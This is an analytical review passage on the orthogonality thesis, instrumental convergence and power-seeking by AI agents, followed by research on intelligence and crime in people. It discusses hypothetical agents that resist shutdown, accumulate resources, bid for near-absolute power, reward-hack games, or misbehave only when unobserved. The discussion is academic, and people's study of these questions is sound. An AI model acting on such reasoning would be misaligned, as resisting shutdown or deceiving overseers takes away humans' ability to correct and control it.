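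Dung's main objection concerns motivation. Philosophers have long argued about the amoralist, a person who understands morality well but does not care about it. He might be a professor of ethics who gives his students excellent advice and feels no inclination to follow it. His existence seems to refute internalism. Internalists don't deny that such people exist, but they usually reply that when this professor says "I ought to keep my promise", he is not making a genuine moral judgement. He may be insincere in the way Hare described, or he may lack the concept.

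The same reply applies to machines. Suppose a superintelligent machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Internalism allows for this. It implies only that the machine did not sincerely judge that killing is wrong, and Dung remarks that this "is not comforting".

The argument therefore depends on an ambiguity in "moral judgement", like the one in Socrates' use of "know". If making a moral judgement includes being motivated by it, then an agent could learn everything there is to learn about ethics without ever making one, and we have no reason to think that intelligence alone would lead it to. If motivation is not included, then the professor makes moral judgements all the time without being motivated by them.

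Many internalists also hold weaker versions of the view. Some say that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, which a machine might not be. Others say that other motives can outweigh this motivation, as in weakness of will. The premise that moral motivation always prevails is therefore the weakest of the four.

Even if the whole argument were sound, a moral agent might not be safe for human beings. Häggström discusses a possibility Bostrom raised in a later book, that the true morality requires maximizing pleasure. A superintelligent agent that acted on this morality might convert all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is very unlikely to be human brains. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humanity keeps the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to produce pleasure.

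### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon object to how writers on AI use the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. As they reconstruct it, the case for an existential risk from AI combines this thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. They think both premises are true, but in different senses of "intelligence", in which case the conclusion does not follow. On their account, escaping human control would take general intelligence, but the thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which does not extend to questioning goals.

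Müller and Cannon's main example is a program with superhuman skill at the board game Go. A program that considers only moves on the board is not dangerous. To be dangerous, it has to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could win by bribing its opponent. But a program that can think about the world beyond the board should also be able to think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They say that any line between the thoughts it can and cannot have seems arbitrary.

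They also compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war. This comparison helps their opponents, because the general changes her mind about which battles to fight but still wants to win the war. However broadly she thinks, she may never question that goal.

Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent agent could reflect on its goals, but argues that it would judge them by the goals it already has. A paperclip maximiser considering whether it would be better to preserve ecosystems would judge each option by how many paperclips it would lead to, so it would nearly always keep its current goal.

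A paperclip maximiser would change its goal in unusual circumstances. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it comes across unless the maximiser adopts conservation as its new goal. If the maximiser agrees, the other AI will build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser agrees at once because doing so will lead to more paperclips.

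Häggström then argues that the Go program can have the thoughts it supposedly cannot, such as whether killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal. He says that for this program "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, so the claim is false, and intelligent agents are good at rejecting false claims. This reply is incomplete, since people who say that killing is bad do not mean that it loses games. Häggström admits that such words might have an objective meaning, and that most of his reply fails if the moral realist's assumptions are all true. His reply answers the charge of ambiguity but does not settle the dispute about moral truth.

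Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people revise their goals. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is doubtful, because hunger strikers put a political cause above food. Häggström has a better explanation, which is that people change their aims partly because they have no clear idea of what they ultimately want.

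People also tend to reconsider a goal when it conflicts with something else they care about, as Müller and Cannon themselves observe. A man raised to count grains of sand might stop because he is lonely. An agent that cared only about counting would have no such reason to stop. Human experience therefore suggests that reflection can change the goals of an agent that has many, but it is poor evidence about an agent with only one.

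A post on the forum LessWrong, *emergent morality in ai weakens the orthogonality thesis*, proposes using this difference. It speculates that a superintelligent system with thousands of competing goals would be safer than one with a single goal, because weighing them all would slow it down before it did anything drastic. The post concedes that so many goals might instead make the system incoherent and more dangerous.

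### Learning to think and learning to care

According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton hypothesizes that learning moral values and learning about the rest of the world depend on each other. Railton cites evidence that includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, a system that became highly intelligent would normally become sensitive to moral considerations as well, and engineers could not easily remove this sensitivity without damaging the system's ability to solve other problems. Railton does not say that this must happen in every possible agent, so he can accept the orthogonality thesis and still think that superintelligent systems are likely to be moral.

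Dung answers that Railton's hypothesis is about abilities, while the thesis is about goals. A superintelligent machine might write better ethics papers than any human and still want only to make paperclips. Its skill at moral reasoning would give it no motive to change that goal.

This answer succeeds if being sensitive to someone's distress means only noticing it. But being sensitive can also mean being moved by the distress, and noticing and being moved may be hard to separate in learning. A small child learns what upsets other people partly because he minds when they are upset, and a child who did not mind might pay less attention and learn less. Dung says that an opponent of the thesis would have to show that an agent needs particular goals to acquire particular abilities. A version of Railton's hypothesis that included caring would be a claim of this kind, and only evidence about how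 minds learn could settle it.

Dung thinks current AI gives some reason to doubt that such goals are necessary. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by rewarding it for certain results, and they can choose almost any results they like. Some systems trained to play video games became very good at the pointless task of going round in circles to collect rewards, instead of playing the game as its designers intended. But these are narrow skills, and Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of real-world problems regardless of which results its developers rewarded.

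### What training and selection favour

The orthogonality thesis allows an intelligent agent to settle on almost any final goal, while the argument from moral truth allows only one. Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, points out that intelligent agents might instead tend to end up with one of a limited number of goals, none of which has to be moral.

Training could narrow the range. Jessica Taylor, a critic of the thesis, gives an example in a comment on the LessWrong post about emergent morality. If developers want a system to win at Minecraft, a video game that involves exploring and gathering materials, rewarding it only for winning fails in practice. Rewarding it for exploring and finding new resources works much better, although the developers' ultimate aim is to win. So when developers train a system this way, some goals lead to much more capable agents than others. Taylor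 accepts that some other kind of design might work equally well with any goal, but she doubts that many designs that people or evolution actually produce would.

Competition is another such process. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay posted on LessWrong in April 2026 under the name lumpenspace, accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence does not lead to human morality. But it argues that an intelligence that reflects on itself and keeps improving is unlikely to stay devoted to something as trivial as paperclips.

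The essay's reason is that keeping such a goal takes effort. As the agent's understanding of physics changes, it must keep working out what counts as a paperclip. It must also resist changes to its own motives that would make it more adaptable, and compete with rivals that have no such goal to maintain. Agents that value intelligence and keeping their options open should therefore win in the long run. The essay draws on the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks that intelligence tends towards more intelligence, not kindness. An earlier post, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point, because a small disturbance will eventually knock the pencil over for good.

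A paperclip maximiser can also pursue intelligence, as a means of making paperclips. The essay grants this but insists that the burden still matters in a competition. How much it matters depends on its size and the length of the competition. Suppose a rival doubles its resources every year while the paperclip maximiser grows 1% more slowly, at 0.99 doublings a year. If the maximiser starts with twice as much as its rival, it will stay ahead for 100 years, but for only ten if it grows 10% more slowly. The essay doesn't estimate how large the burden is, so it doesn't show which case is more realistic.

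The maximiser might also use its lead to eliminate its rivals and end the competition. The essay calls this the strongest objection, and answers that controlling everything would be extremely difficult and would require the victor to keep becoming more intelligent. That may be true, but the victor could become more intelligent to protect its paperclips. Without competitors, the argument no longer explains why the final goal should change.

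It is also unclear whether competition favours intelligence. One reader of the essay commented that ants are enormously successful, and that large numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might defeat a few very clever ones. The author replied that ants are not competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. This is a fair answer about ants, but programs that copy themselves using almost no resources could adapt much faster than ants.

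The selection argument concerns which agents are likely to arise and last, so even if it works, it doesn't refute Bostrom's thesis, which is about which agents are possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online reference article, gives a stronger version, in which an intelligent agent can exist with any goal and the only added difficulty is working out how to achieve that goal. The selection argument doesn't refute this version either, since agents with trivial goals could be as simple as it implies and still lose to others. The argument does matter to forecasts, but it offers little comfort, because an agent that wanted only to become more intelligent could be as indifferent to people as one that wanted only paperclips.

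People can do the selecting too. A comment on another forum post, *orthogonality is expensive*, suggests that if AI improves slowly and developers delete every system that misbehaves, the remaining systems will tend to be friendly. The comment assumes the systems do not deceive their developers. Otherwise the policy would also favour systems that misbehave only when unobserved.

### What people expect of intelligent machines

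Most people have never heard of the orthogonality thesis, but they have expectations about intelligent machines. Myers and Everett studied these expectations in nine preregistered experiments with about 3,900 people, mainly in Britain. They told participants about a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, and asked how moral, trustworthy and dangerous he or it would be.

In one experiment, 695 people read that experts had rated a man called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI either extremely high or very low in intelligence or morality. They expected both the man and the machine to be more moral when described as highly intelligent. Described intelligence accounted for about 11% of the variation in their ratings of morality. They also expected the highly moral agent to be more intelligent.

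These participants might have meant only that an intelligent agent understands moral rules better, which would be reasonable to expect. So in later experiments Myers and Everett told participants to think of intelligence purely as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. They then asked separately about moral competence, such as whether the agent could predict the good and bad effects of its actions, and moral motivation, such as whether it wanted to help others and avoid harm.

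In one of these experiments, 362 people rated an agent of low intelligence, then rated it again after a scientific breakthrough had made it vastly more intelligent. Their ratings of its moral competence rose most, but they also expected it to care more, with ratings of moral motivation rising by 1.07 standard deviations for the AI and 0.56 for Tom. Trust in the AI rose by 1.05 standard deviations, while trust in Tom hardly changed. Myers and Everett asked another 365 people directly how greater intelligence would change an agent. This group also expected moral motivation to increase, by about as much for Tom as for the AI.

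Greater intelligence made the AI seem more dangerous in some of the experiments, less dangerous in others, and made no difference in others. The 365 people whom Myers and Everett asked directly expected the AI to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous as its intelligence increased. These answers are consistent, because a person can expect an agent to mean well and still worry about how much damage it could do.

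The results may overstate how much people think intelligence makes an agent care. One of the three questions about moral motivation was about how fair the agent was, including whether it was unbiased and impartial. Someone could expect an intelligent machine to be impartial just because it makes fewer mistakes. The stories also didn't include what Tom or OmegaAI wanted, so participants may have assumed that the agent's goals were decent and that it would now pursue them better. Myers and Everett note that they asked about imaginary agents and did not observe how people treat real ones.

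Myers and Everett call the inference from intelligence to morality a "moral illusion", but it can still lead people to true conclusions about the AI systems they use. They cite research which found that more capable models now tend to agree more with human moral judgements. Myers and Everett attribute this mostly to developers' efforts to train models to behave well, and they worry that people who credit intelligence instead will see less need for those efforts.

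## Whether capable agents seek power as a means to their goals

An agent that wants only to make paperclips may still seek power, because power would help it make them. Thomas Hobbes made a similar argument about people in *Leviathan* (1651). He defined a man's power as his present means of obtaining some future apparent good, and in chapter 11 he attributed to all mankind a "restless desire of power after power" that ends only in death. He explained this desire mainly by insecurity, since even someone content with moderate power cannot be sure of keeping it without acquiring more. For example, a farmer may need guards to protect his field, then more land to feed the guards. Hobbes wrote that even kings, who have the most power, work to secure it through laws at home and wars abroad.

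Hobbes's farmer needs guards only because he has neighbours, but some writers on AI have argued that even an agent with no rivals would have reasons to seek power. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless explicitly counteracted. He thought that without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources.

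Bostrom developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because these would raise their chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. He lists five: survival, keeping one's present final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. A machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi might not value its own existence, but it can't calculate more digits if someone destroys it, and it can calculate them faster with more computers. Bostrom thinks that even a modest goal can lead to unlimited acquisition. A machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to check its count, as long as checking didn't require giving up anything it valued.

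Philosophers have disputed whether agents have reason to keep their goals. Bostrom thinks they usually do, because giving up a goal normally makes it less likely to be achieved, as with Häggström's paperclip maximiser. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require agents to keep their goals. Instrumental rationality means taking the means to the goals one has, and an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing to pursue it. This seems right about a goal that fades unnoticed, but it is less convincing about a paperclip maximiser deciding today whether to let an engineer rewrite it tomorrow, since it still wants paperclips when it decides. Bostrom also accepts that agents sometimes have reason to change their goals. An agent that wants others to trust it may choose to make keeping its promises a final goal, and someone who decides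 to have a child may expect to come to value the child for its own sake.

Greater intelligence is supposed to strengthen these tendencies, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it. A simple pi calculator might let someone unplug it because it doesn't understand that this would stop the calculation. A highly intelligent one would understand, and might also invent more efficient ways of acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines self-copying spacecraft that would let an agent collect material from much of the universe using little more than the resources needed to build the first one.

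But an intelligent agent would also notice when power is not worth having. Bostrom points out that an agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for knowledge of its own, and that the sea squirt larva digests part of its brain once it has settled on a rock. Intelligence should therefore make an agent seek power only when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and the thesis depends on how often they do.

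### Counting the goals that favour power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, approached this question mathematically. They imagine an agent that moves step by step through a finite set of states, such as positions in a game. A reward function gives each state a number, which represents how much the agent values being there. Later rewards count for less: if the discount rate γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 on the next step is worth 9 now. The agent always follows the best possible plan. Its power in a state s is its average ability to collect reward from there:

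POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there and cannot change it. They then average over all the reward functions the agent might have. The factor at the front turns the total into an average per step, which keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

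Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state stays there forever and gets whatever reward that state has, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can choose the better of two states to stay in permanently has power 2/3, and one that can choose the best of three has power 3/4.

Suppose an agent in a corridor can either press a switch that shuts it down permanently or go through a door to a room with three possible outcomes, A, B and C. It cannot come back, and it cares only about where it ends up. If it ranks the four outcomes, including shutdown, at random, each is equally likely to rank first, so the best outcome is behind the door 3 times in 4.

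Turner and colleagues reach a similar result without assuming that goals are random. An agent that gives shutdown a reward of 10, A 6, B 3 and C 1 will use the switch. But the same four numbers can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the 10 in only 6 of them. In the other 18, the agent opens the door. They call an action better for "most" reward functions if, whatever the starting numbers, it is the better choice in at least as many rearrangements as the alternative is.

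The proof works by swapping rewards. If an arrangement of rewards makes shutdown best, swapping shutdown's reward with A's makes the door the better choice. Different starting arrangements give different results, so the arrangements that make the switch better cannot outnumber those that make the door better. Swapping with B or C also works, which is why three times as many arrangements make the door better here.

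The same method applies to much larger settings, as long as the options one choice leaves open include a copy of those the other leaves open. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck with the "game over" screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other situations. Surviving is best under most ways of rewarding these situations, even though most of those ways are nothing like the game's real scoring.

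Even in these models, power is not always worth seeking. Turner and colleagues describe a case in which one route gives access to three final destinations and a shortcut gives access to only two of them. The longer route offers more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the shortcut is best 2 times in 3, because an agent has no reason to take the longer route if the shortcut leads to its favourite destination.

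The formula also assumes that an agent will follow the best possible plan, even if the agent could never find it. By this standard, anyone who can choose a lottery ticket has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore offer another measure, based on the best plan the agent knows, so that an agent can gain power by learning. In one example with five final outcomes and rewards that are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings has power 1/2. Its power rises to 3/4 once it has learned how to reach three of the outcomes, and to 5/6 once it has learned how to reach all five.

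The shutdown result applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, so temporary losses of reward make no difference to them. These agents also know everything relevant about their situation and plan perfectly. Turner and colleagues say that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. They only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

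### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that discussions of the thesis run together three claims:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. They are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

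The case for expecting a catastrophe needs the last claim, but most of the arguments support only the first. Thorstad says he could use more money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people seek some money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He thinks this is partly because most people don't find ruling it appealing.

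The bank example depends on the agent caring about more than one thing. A paperclip maximiser doesn't care about fairness, and would rob the bank if that led to more paperclips. So Thorstad needs a reason to expect that AI systems will have something like scruples. He points out that language models understand morality well. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model can reason well about morality, but not necessarily that moral reasons would motivate its actions.

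Thorstad's objection to the theorem applies even to agents without scruples. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can never leave but can move around in freely. Each state is a harmless activity, such as counting sheep. Suppose Dreamland has nine states and the room behind the door still has three outcomes. If the agent ranks all twelve at random, there is a 3 in 4 chance that the best one is in Dreamland. The counting method that favoured opening the door now favours staying harmless by the same margin.

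If counting states shows what an agent will prefer, engineers could therefore make an agent safe by giving it enough harmless things to do. It is more natural to reply that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between nine ways of counting sheep and would value them about equally. But then we cannot predict the agent's preferences from the number of states, and the original count is no better as a guide.

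The original conclusion can survive this objection if we make an assumption about the agent's goals. People mostly build machines to change the outside world, for example by making paperclips or curing diseases. An agent with a goal like this may care a great deal about the differences between outcomes A, B and C, and not at all about the differences between the states in Dreamland. For such an agent, entering Dreamland is as much a failure as shutting down, so it has good reason to avoid both. But this reason comes from the agent's goal, and counting rearrangements adds little to it.

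Thorstad also asks why rearranged goals should matter. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. If we rearranged the values he gives to these four outcomes in every possible way, he would choose a crime in 18 of the 24 arrangements. But this does not mean he had a 3 in 4 chance of becoming a criminal, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. The count would be a better guide to machines whose training left their goals largely to chance.

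### Goals chosen at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants for the sake of argument that the goals of a superintelligent agent, which he calls Sia, might be random, and asks what Sia would then be likely to do. Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is not likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, if Sia wants only to fetch you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the milk.

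In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For example, trying to become a billionaire might improve someone's chances of achieving a goal compared with doing nothing, but worsen them compared with the best use of that time.

Gallow assumes that we have no reason to expect Sia to like one outcome more than another, that she is as likely to like an outcome more than we expect as to like it less by the same amount, and that we can't infer how much she likes one outcome from how much she likes any other. Given these assumptions, in a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one gives her vast resources and the other destroys her.

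This result is compatible with the one in the corridor case. Shutdown beats outcome A in exactly half of the 24 arrangements, and the same is true for B and for C. Opening the door is best more often because the agent can then choose whichever of the three it likes most. Gallow also finds that when Sia makes a series of decisions, she tends to favour acts that give her more choices later. She tends to preserve her desires too, as Bostrom predicted. But he finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or more resources.

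He does find a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. A gamble with many possible results usually averages good ones with bad ones, so it is less likely to be the best option or the worst. Suppose two acts each have a certain outcome, and a third gives an equal chance of four other outcomes. If the value Sia places on each outcome is drawn at random from the same bell curve, each certain act is her best option about 36% of the time, and the gamble about 28%. This bias need not lead her to seek power. If Sia is a new and disruptive kind of agent, her survival might leave more to chance than her death.

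Gallow assumes that we can't infer how much Sia likes one outcome from how much it likes others, which is unrealistic. An agent that likes having a million paperclips will probably also like having a million and one. Agents whose preferences follow patterns like this often want more of something, and resources usually help them get it. Gallow's results may therefore understate how often such agents would seek resources.

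### When near-absolute power is within reach

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis. He treats power as the ability to affect how likely different outcomes are. If one position lets an agent do everything another would and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. Survival usually gives an agent this advantage, since a surviving agent can normally do nothing and get the same result as if it had died. Free information has a similar advantage, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

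Real choices usually open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and reliably indicate which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. For example, if there are four possible outcomes, an agent in one position might be able to rule out any one of them, leaving each of the others with a 1/3 chance. In another position, it might be able to raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

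An agent facing four possible outcomes might be able either to rule one out or to raise the chance of one to 1/2, with the other outcomes equally likely in either case. An agent that considers three outcomes perfect and the fourth worthless will prefer to rule out the fourth, because this guarantees a perfect result, while raising the chance of one perfect outcome to 1/2 would give it only a 5/6 chance of a perfect result. An agent that considers one outcome perfect and the rest worthless will prefer to raise the chance of the perfect one to 1/2, since ruling out another would raise it only to 1/3. The two agents want different kinds of power because they differ in how many outcomes satisfy them.

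Near-absolute power would satisfy both agents, because it would let them bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected value. Most such agents would find this much power tempting even at considerable risk, unless they already expected to do very well or had to give up a great deal to seek it.

How much risk such an agent would accept in a bid for power depends on what it expects if it does nothing and how much it could gain. Suppose the worst outcome has a value of 0 and the best has a value of 1, and that a bid for power leads to one or the other. An agent that expects 0.2 if it does nothing will make the attempt whenever its chance of success is above 20%, while an agent that already expects 0.95 will do so only if its chance is above 95%. A smaller gain justifies less risk. If success would raise an agent's prospects only from 0.5 to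 0.6, and failure would still leave it with 0, it needs a chance of success above 83%.

### People with scruples and rivals

This calculation leaves out scruples. People usually care about many things besides their main ambition, including some of the people who stand in their way. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state that seeks power need not destroy all its competitors, because it may care at least a little about the people who live in them. But a little concern may not be enough when there is a great deal to gain. Someone who weighs a scruple against other things will abandon it if the gain is large enough, and is therefore more dangerous than someone who refuses to consider murder at all.

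Rivals make bids for power harder and less likely to succeed. Tarsney notes that in today's human world even the most powerful individuals cannot hope for anything like absolute power, and that pursuing power can mean giving up a quiet private life. The instrumental convergence thesis may therefore be of little use for predicting which people will seek high office. It fits more modest behaviour better, such as saving money, making allies and locking doors.

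However, rivals also cause the insecurity that Hobbes described, which gives people a defensive reason to seek power. Hobbes's remedy was a government strong enough to protect everyone, so that the farmer could dismiss his guards. But this remedy also creates an office with near-absolute power, the kind most likely to tempt people who would otherwise have been content to farm.

An agent can seek power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together who would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each has complete power over the order, and nobody loses by it. Conflict arises when people want different things and are unwilling to give way. Saving for retirement increases a person's power without reducing anyone else's, whereas buying the only well in a village gives the buyer power over the neighbours.

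An agent's capability can also affect its willingness to do harm, even if its goals and scruples stay the same. For example, two colonels might be equally unhappy with their government and equally untroubled by the thought of overthrowing it. Each would attempt a coup if he thought it had more than a 20% chance of success. One commands a remote border post and puts his chances at 5%, so he stays loyal. The other is a better planner, commands the garrison in the capital and puts his chances at 40%, so he attempts one.

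## Intelligence and wrongdoing in people

Criminal records suggest that more intelligent people commit fewer crimes. We might expect the opposite if better planners expect to get away with more, as the colonel in the capital does. Researchers usually measure intelligence with IQ tests, which consist largely of puzzles about words, numbers and shapes. The tests are scaled so that the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. *Self-Reported Violent Offending Among Subjects with Genius-Level IQ Scores* (Oleson and Chappell, 2012) gives the usual estimate that offenders score about eight points below average.

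Even with that gap, a randomly chosen offender will outscore a randomly chosen member of the public about 35% of the time, if offenders' scores are as spread out as everyone else's. In the early twentieth century, the American psychologist Henry Goddard popularised the theory that low intelligence was a principal cause of crime. But as *Mediating the Low Verbal Intelligence–Early Adult Offending Relationship With Pro-Aggression Attitudes* recounts, later researchers found that lawbreakers often outscored many army draftees and most prison officers.

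### Violent crime among Swedish brothers

The largest study to separate intelligence from upbringing is Frisell, Pawitan and Långström's *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (2012). They linked official registers for 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975. Sweden then had compulsory military service, so nearly all men took an intelligence test at about 18, scored from 1 to 9 with an average of 5. They compared these scores with convictions between 1973 and 2009 for violent crimes such as homicide, assault, robbery and arson. They left out sexual offences, which may have different causes.

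The lower a man's score, the more likely he was to have a conviction, and this held across the whole scale. Among the brothers in the study, men with no violent conviction averaged 5.2 and men with at least one averaged 3.8. Those with convictions for robbery or homicide averaged 3.6.

A neglectful or violent home could produce this pattern by itself, if it both lowered a boy's test score and made him violent. Adjusting for family income, town size and whether the mother was single made almost no difference, but these are crude measures of a boy's upbringing. Frisell and colleagues therefore compared brothers, who share much of their upbringing, to see whether the less intelligent brother was still more likely to have a conviction.

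| Type of brothers | Association across families | Association within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Half-brothers raised apart | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Half-brothers raised together | −0.18 | −0.13 |
| Full brothers raised together | −0.19 | −0.10 |

The figures are coefficients from a model that converts test scores into probabilities of conviction. A figure further below zero means a stronger link between low scores and violence. Suppose a man with an average score has a 5.5% chance of conviction. A man who scores two points lower would have a chance of about 11% if the coefficient is −0.19, and about 8% if it is −0.10.

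The association shrinks by nearly half among full brothers. Some of this shrinkage comes from random error in the test scores. Comparing brothers removes the differences in intelligence between families but not this error, so error makes up a larger share of the differences that remain. Frisell and colleagues calculated that if upbringing played no part, a test as reliable as this one probably was would give a coefficient between −0.14 and −0.17 for full brothers. Error could explain the observed coefficient of −0.10 only if the test were implausibly unreliable. They conclude that something brothers share when they grow up together, perhaps the way their parents treat them, explains part of the association but not most of it.

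The part of the association that remains might be an effect of intelligence, but comparing brothers cannot establish this. Full brothers share only about half of the genes that vary between people, and one may be much more impulsive than the other. If impulsive boys do worse on tests and also get into more fights, the less intelligent brother will tend to be the more violent one even if intelligence has no effect on violence. Raising people's intelligence, as some advocates of human enhancement propose, might therefore prevent much less violence than the original association suggests.

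Delinquency may also lower test scores, for example because delinquent boys miss school, but this can't be the whole explanation. The encyclopedia article *Intelligence and Crime* describes a study by Stattin and Klackenberg-Larsson, who followed 122 Swedish males from age three to thirty. Those with four or more registered offences had an average IQ of 91, compared with 102 for those with none, and IQ at three already correlated with later crime at −0.25.

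### The most intelligent offenders

Crime declines steadily as intelligence rises across most of the scale, but the decline may not continue at the very top. In *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort*, Schwartz, Savolainen and colleagues (2015) tested whether the relationship was a straight line among Finnish men born in 1987, using nine measures of offending from official records. They found that it mostly was, with slight curves at the lowest and highest levels of ability. Thompson (2015), in *Dull minds and criminal acts*, quotes their estimate that men in the lowest three of nine score bands were 3.6 times as likely as men in the top three to have a felony conviction by age 21.

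Mears and Cochran (2013), in *What Is the Effect of IQ on Offending?*, found a more pronounced curve in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, an American survey. People with low or high IQs offended less than those in between. Those with very low IQs may offend less because they are more closely supervised and have fewer opportunities. Mears and Cochran tried to compare people with different IQs but similar backgrounds. They warn that this may be impossible to do properly, since there may be too few poor people with very high scores or rich people with very low ones.

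Neither study reveals much about people with exceptionally high IQs, who are rare in any general sample. For *Criminal Genius*, Oleson (2016) sought them out by sending questionnaires to members of a society for people with very high IQs, to people at elite universities and to prisoners in Britain and the United States. He received answers from 465 people with IQs of at least 130, averaging 148.7. They reported whether they had ever committed each of 72 offences, from abusing privileges at work to homicide, and how often. A comparison group of 756 students, with an average IQ of 115.4, answered the same questions.

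To Oleson's surprise, the high-IQ group admitted to more crime than the comparison group, with higher rates for 50 of the 72 offences. The proportion admitting to at least one white-collar offence rose by about three percentage points with each ten-point band of IQ, although these offences included copying copyrighted material as well as manipulating accounts. Oleson and Chappell also found higher rates of violent crime in the high-IQ group, but they counted attempted suicide as one of their eight violent crimes.

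These results don't show that very intelligent people offend more than average people. Oleson's comparison group was itself well above average, and it included no prisoners. He surveyed this group seven years after the high-IQ group, and he had to estimate some people's IQs from their education or occupation. Because people chose whether to answer, those with an interesting criminal past may have been more likely to reply. The study does show that people with very high IQs can report a great many offences, many of which never reach a court.

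### Who gets caught

Clever offenders may appear in fewer records because they are better at avoiding detection, an idea criminologists call the differential detection hypothesis. In an endorsement on the UC Press website, the criminologist David Farrington says Oleson's book found that high-IQ people report more offences but are more likely to escape detection and punishment. Frisell and colleagues also think less intelligent violent offenders are probably easier to identify and worse at deceiving the police and defending themselves in court.

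Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva tested the hypothesis on New Zealand teenagers in *IQ and Delinquency* (1988). They compared delinquents known to the police with delinquents who admitted to offences but had escaped police attention. Both groups had lower IQs than other teenagers, and their scores did not clearly differ. This is good evidence that detection does not explain the whole association between low IQ and ordinary delinquency. It is weaker evidence about adult fraud, because hiding false accounts for twenty years takes more planning than getting away with breaking a window.

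Age also matters. Stewart-Williams notes in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime* that the Finnish records covered ages 15 to 21. Few people that young control a pension fund or can award a government contract. The most intelligent of them are likely to hold more than their share of such positions later, and they may see a chance to embezzle very differently from a chance to start a fight.

In *Increased Executive Functioning, Attention, and Cortical Thickness in White-Collar Criminals* (2012), Adrian Raine and colleagues compared 21 white-collar criminals with 21 people who had similar levels of offending in general. The white-collar criminals did better on a test of executive functioning, which includes planning and switching between rules. This suggests that white-collar offenders have different abilities from other offenders, but the study was small and needs repeating before anyone relies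 on the result.

### The brilliant psychopath

Films often portray the psychopath as an evil genius, an idea that has a source in psychiatry. Psychopathy is a cluster of traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse, superficial charm, manipulativeness and impulsiveness. The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley gave the first influential modern description of it in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941). He thought the typical psychopath was "usually more clever than the average person" (quoted in Bate, Boduszek and colleagues, 2014, *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample*).

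Later measurements do not support his view. Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell (2018), in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems*, combined 105 correlations from studies covering 27,094 people and found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy. If both traits follow bell curves, this means that about 52% of people with below-average intelligence have above-average psychopathy, compared with 48% of people with above-average intelligence. The correlation was somewhat stronger, at −0.13, for antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis that depends more on a history of bad behaviour than on traits such as callousness.

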